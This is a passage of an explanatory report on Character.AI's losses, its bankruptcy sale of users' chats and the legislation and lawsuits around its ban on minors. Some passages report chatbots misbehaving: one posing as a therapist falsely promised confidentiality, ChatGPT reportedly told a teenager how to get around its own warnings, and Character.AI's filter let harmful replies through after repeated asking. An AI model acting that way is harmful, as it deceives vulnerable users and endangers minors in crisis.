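| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Highest subscription revenue | $2.8 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Even in its best month, the company would not have earned enough to pay for computing at the reduced 2026 rate, let alone staff or lawyers. 404 Media describes $5.3 million as the peak monthly revenue, while PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that monthly revenue "exceeded" that figure. This discrepancy would change the conclusion only if revenue had gone far above $5.3 million.

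The company had tried to close the gap by introducing advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, cutting staff, moving to cheaper hardware and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. According to PYMNTS, companion apps took in $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, so demand for companions in general was not the problem.

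Adams also blamed legal costs and said that the litigation had worried potential investors. Their worry may have hurt the company more than the legal bills did, since a company that loses money every month depends on new funding. Yet Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but judging by the monthly figures, the company would likely have been in serious difficulty anyway.

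The ban is not among the reported reasons. It may have reduced the company's advertising and subscription income, but every conversation costs money to run, and teenagers who chatted for free for hours may have cost more than they brought in. It is also unclear how much the ban contributed to the fall from 20 million to 12 million monthly users, because the company was adding advertisements and switching to cheaper models over much of the same period, and Koebler argues that these savings made the product worse.

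### The sale and the users' conversations

Disney made the first offer. In September 2025 it had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. A year later it hired Anand as chief technology officer and agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. It also agreed to have former Character.AI employees it had hired help keep the platform running during the bankruptcy. The licence did not include users' data, so their conversations would go to whoever bought the platform.

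Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia responded within two days of the filing. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that they asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of data. They set nine conditions. In early November the company published a 48-page draft contract for bidders that included none of them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

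By late November the group had grown to 42 and was asking the court to reject the planned auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, linked to users' profiles, along with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. More than 2.1 million of the accounts were registered to minors. The attorneys general also quoted the privacy policy in which the company had told users it did not sell personal information. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the only disclosed bidder had existed for one day when the company picked it.

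Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told the tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of the models as well as the data, because the company might have trained the models on conversations it had no right to collect. Jones acknowledges the argument that the business was losing millions of dollars a month and would lose value during a delay.

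In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform, brand and AI models. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies Smirks and Pangs as a shell company formed in November and owned by a fund of Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

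Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform running, and adult users' chats will move with their accounts. The company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer, which at least partly meets the attorneys general's most urgent objection. It did not say whether it would delete the children's data or who would hold it in the meantime. The promise also depends on the age check, because the buyer will receive the chats of any child who has passed as an adult.

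The sale may restrict teenagers whose ages the company does know more than the 2025 ban did. Without a transferred account, they would presumably lose their old chats and Stories as well. Not transferring their accounts would also suit a buyer who wanted to exclude minors and so avoid most of the duties in Adam's Law.

Families who have not settled may find it harder to recover damages. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company sought to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. A buyer on those terms would generally not be liable for past harm. The families would have to seek payment from what remained of the old company. Kentucky's suit also names the founders personally, who are not part of the company's bankruptcy.

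In early December 2026, the sale still needed court approval. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around 31 December, the day before Adam's Law takes effect.

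## How far the testimony explains the law and the ban

The hearing cannot have shaped the text of SB 243, because California's legislature had passed the final version five days earlier (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025; Bloomberg Law, *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California*, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Padilla introduces SB 243 |
| 3 June | The state Senate passes it |
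| August | The Raines sue OpenAI; Padilla writes to every state legislator about Adam's death |
| 4 September | Amendments weaken the bill |
| 10 September | The Assembly passes it, 59–1 |
| 11 September | The Senate gives final approval, 33–3; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announces an inquiry into seven chatbot companies |
| 16 September | US Senate hearing; parents file new lawsuits against Character.AI |
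| 18 September | Hawley demands documents from five companies |
| 22 September | SB 243 reaches Governor Newsom |
| 13 October | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 |
| 28 October | Hawley announces the GUARD Act, a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces its ban |

### The governor's signature

There is little sign that the testimony influenced Newsom, though it could still have done so. Tech Policy Press reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that his office had consulted on the bill's latest amendments. If so, his staff were helping settle the text before the hearing, which suggests he already expected to sign something like it. Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, had also come to accept SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter AB 1064.

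Several witnesses would have preferred AB 1064 to SB 243. Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* reported that Adam Raine's parents were among those urging Newsom to approve AB 1064. Common Sense Media, Torney's employer, had sponsored that bill. The group's chief executive, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Any influence the testimony may have had on Newsom fell short of what these witnesses wanted.

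### Garcia and the Raines in California

Megan Garcia influenced SB 243 through state politics. She held a press conference with State Senator Steve Padilla earlier in 2025 and testified for the bill at several hearings in California, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. When Newsom signed it, she thanked Padilla and his co-authors for acting quickly. Her statement appeared in the office's press release *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, which cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine and the FTC inquiry, but not the hearing in Washington.

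The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI also preceded the hearing. Bellan (2025) wrote in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* that SB 243 "gained momentum" after Adam's death. The votes show little change, since two Assembly committees had already approved the bill 11–1 and 9–1 in July, before the family sued. Public attention may have helped the bill survive industry opposition, but it did not make the bill stricter, and the amendments that weakened it came after the lawsuit.

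The family's connection to Adam's Law is much clearer. Legislators named it after Matthew Raine's son, and Senator Steve Padilla's office said the law's three authors had worked "side by side with families and children's advocates". The Raines thanked the authors and called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". It is unclear whether the family helped draft any of it.

Even so, the hearing may not have been the reason for Adam's Law. The law took much of its content from AB 1064, which legislators had written before the parents testified. Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064. Padilla presented Adam's Law as a substitute for federal action, saying that California was "filling the regulatory void".

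### Why Character.AI acted

Given the dates, the hearing could more easily have influenced the ban than the law. In the part of its announcement quoted by SiliconANGLE, Character.AI cited "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators. The questions concerned what teenagers might encounter in chats and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The company also said it had considered feedback from safety experts and parents. It did not name the hearing in the passages reporters quoted.

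Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, gave a somewhat different account. In Mashable's *Character.AI: No more chats for teens* (2025), he denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the ban and called it "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects of chatbot conversations on teenagers were unknown. He also mentioned OpenAI's acknowledgement, after a teenage user's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable. According to the Deccan Herald, he told another interviewer that the company would eventually have made the change anyway.

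Anand had reason to play down outside pressure, because families were suing the company over the safety of its product. His public position had also changed quickly. In August he told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers made clear it was entertainment, according to Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*. Several things happened between that interview and the ban.

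Parents filed more lawsuits against Character.AI on the day of the hearing, and an older case was about to return to open court. Jane Doe told senators in written answers (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) that an arbitrator had recently ruled that the arbitration clause could not bind her son. The dispute had delayed her case by about ten months. Banning minors could limit future claims, though it could not undo past harm. Fortune (2026) also suggested that limiting claims was a motive for the ban.

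The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they limit harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. Torney (2025) told senators in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that such a study need not lead to enforcement. But the FTC inquiry fits the company's reference to "questions from regulators" better than a Senate hearing does. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company had introduced the ban at least partly in response to regulatory scrutiny.

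Senator Hawley's letter demanding documents is the most direct link between the hearing and the company. Its deadline was 17 October, twelve days before the company announced the ban. A senator is not a regulator in the usual sense, but the company may have been using the word loosely when it referred to regulators.

SB 243 may have made a ban more attractive to Character.AI, although it did not require one. The law requires extra protections in chat for every user the company knows is a minor, and the company's new model for estimating users' ages would identify more of them as minors.

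The GUARD Act probably came too late to affect Character.AI's decision to ban under-18 chat. Hawley announced the bill on 28 October, the same day Anand discussed the ban in an interview. The company may have known a bill was coming, but it already had a plan and a timetable.

A September report co-published by the Heat Initiative documented harmful exchanges between Character.AI chatbots and test accounts registered to minors. The company told Mashable that some of the exchanges broke its rules and that it had adjusted its filters. In October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations.

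The evidence is strongest for the FTC inquiry as a cause of the ban, because Character.AI cited regulators, and the lawsuits gave it an obvious financial motive. The hearing probably added to the pressure, but nothing public shows that the company would have kept teenage chat without it. When Ars Technica asked about the testimony in September, a spokesperson expressed sympathy for the families but disputed some of the mothers' claims. According to *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*, the company denied offering Doe $100 or claiming that its liability was limited to that sum, and denied withholding Sewell's chat logs from Garcia.

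### How observers connected the events

Few observers claimed to know why the company acted, and those who gave a reason did not single out the hearing. Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress described the ban as voluntary self-regulation, like age ratings for films. She told Bloomberg Government that other companies might follow because of government probes and the public outcry over the lawsuits. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility this way.

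Two advocacy groups put more weight on outside pressure. In Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), Josh Golin compared the ban to promises that companies such as Instagram had made under "government pressure and bad PR". Keri Rodrigues came closest to crediting parents, saying in the National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025) that they had been "shouting from the rooftops" and that the industry was "only now waking up". She mentioned that week's launch of the GUARD Act but not the September hearing.

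Most reporters described the order of events without claiming a cause. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) placed the ban after "growing pressure from lawmakers and a raft of lawsuits", while TIME placed it "in the wake of" Garcia's lawsuit and others. Mashable noted that the ban came six weeks after parents filed new lawsuits. It did not mention the hearing, which took place on the day they filed. The law firm ZwillGen described SB 243 against a background of lawsuits and concern among state and federal lawmakers.

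A hearing can also affect companies before anyone testifies. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced plans for a teenage version of ChatGPT before the hearing. But the Raines had sued OpenAI the month before, so the hearing may not have been the main reason for that announcement either.

### What the witnesses got

Torney and Matthew Raine answered senators' follow-up questions on 21 October, eight days after Newsom signed SB 243, and both still wanted Congress to act. Torney asked for federal limits on companion chatbots for children that closely followed those in AB 1064, which Newsom had just vetoed, and he attached the bill's findings. On this point, California influenced the proposals made in Washington as well as the other way round.

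In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) asked for mandatory safety testing, real penalties and an end to all conversations between minors and ChatGPT about self-harm. He also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. He said that ChatGPT often gave Adam no crisis referral and that when it did display warnings, it also told him how to get around them. Doe described a similar weakness in Character.AI's filter, which could hide a harmful reply but let the child keep asking until another harmful reply got through.

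Doe was more cautious than Raine about ending conversations, because cutting off someone in crisis could make them feel worse. She wanted companies to prevent such exchanges, and to alert a linked parent and contact rescue services when a user was in danger.

In the table, "met" means the measure provides substantially what the witness asked for. The ban column covers only Character.AI's users under 18.

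| Request | SB 243 | Character.AI's ban | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance (Garcia, Torney) | Unmet | Partly met: age model with unknown error rates | Met |
| No AI companions for minors (Garcia, Torney) | Unmet | Partly met: no open-ended chat, but Stories remain | Unmet: companies may admit minors with safeguards |
| Safety testing before release (Doe, Garcia, Raine, Torney) | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met: companies assess their own risks; independent audits come later |
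| No self-harm conversations with minors (Raine) | Partly met: crisis protocol | Partly met: removes open-ended chat | Partly met: reasonable measures, no guarantee |
| Alerts to parents (Doe) | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met: in some emergencies |
| No romantic or sexual output to children (Garcia) | Partly met: limited sexual content rule | Partly met: Kentucky alleges that Stories still allows it | Partly met: reasonable measures |
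| Frequent reminders that a chatbot is AI (Prinstein) | Partly met: every three hours for known minors | Unmet | Met |
| Protection of children's data (Prinstein) | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met: limits on memory and targeted advertising |
| Liability for harm (Doe, Garcia, Prinstein, Torney) | Met: injured users can sue | Unmet | Partly met: families can sue over certain duties |

Doe and Torney also wanted a ban on forced arbitration, but Padilla's office did not list one among the main provisions of Adam's Law. In *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) asked for researchers to have access to companies' algorithms and to data that they could link, with users' consent, to health outcomes. Such data could eventually help show how often chatbots cause lasting harm.

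Adam's Law meets more of the requests than SB 243 does, but this is weak evidence that the hearing produced it, because Common Sense Media was campaigning in both places. The group's agreement with OpenAI in early 2026 already included age verification, parental controls and audits, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office (*Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*).

### The GUARD Act

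The hearing's influence is easiest to see in Congress. Six weeks after chairing it, Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act with Katie Britt, who had questioned the witnesses, and three Democrats. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves attended the launch, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

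The bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors, as Torney and Garcia had asked. Chatbots would have to tell users that they are not human and have no professional credentials, which partly addresses Prinstein's concern about chatbots posing as therapists. The bill would also require age verification for all chatbot users and set criminal fines of up to $100,000 per offence, according to K-12 Dive. The offences include sexually explicit exchanges with minors and encouraging them to commit violence. Hawley's summaries do not include a new right for families to sue, although most of the witnesses had asked for some form of liability.

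At the launch, Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". If he was relying on Common Sense Media's survey, his figure was wrong, since only a third of its respondents reported any social use.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, again with parents watching (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Fox News wrote that testimony from families had "driven" the vote. This is the strongest causal claim any of these observers made, and it is plausible because the bill's sponsor had organised the hearing and kept the families involved.

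The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, but PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported in May that the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote. Civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill's age checks would also apply to adults who use general-purpose chatbots.

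The House and Senate were meanwhile pursuing different child-safety measures. The House passed its package on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four other proposals, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

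The GUARD Act had apparently not become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
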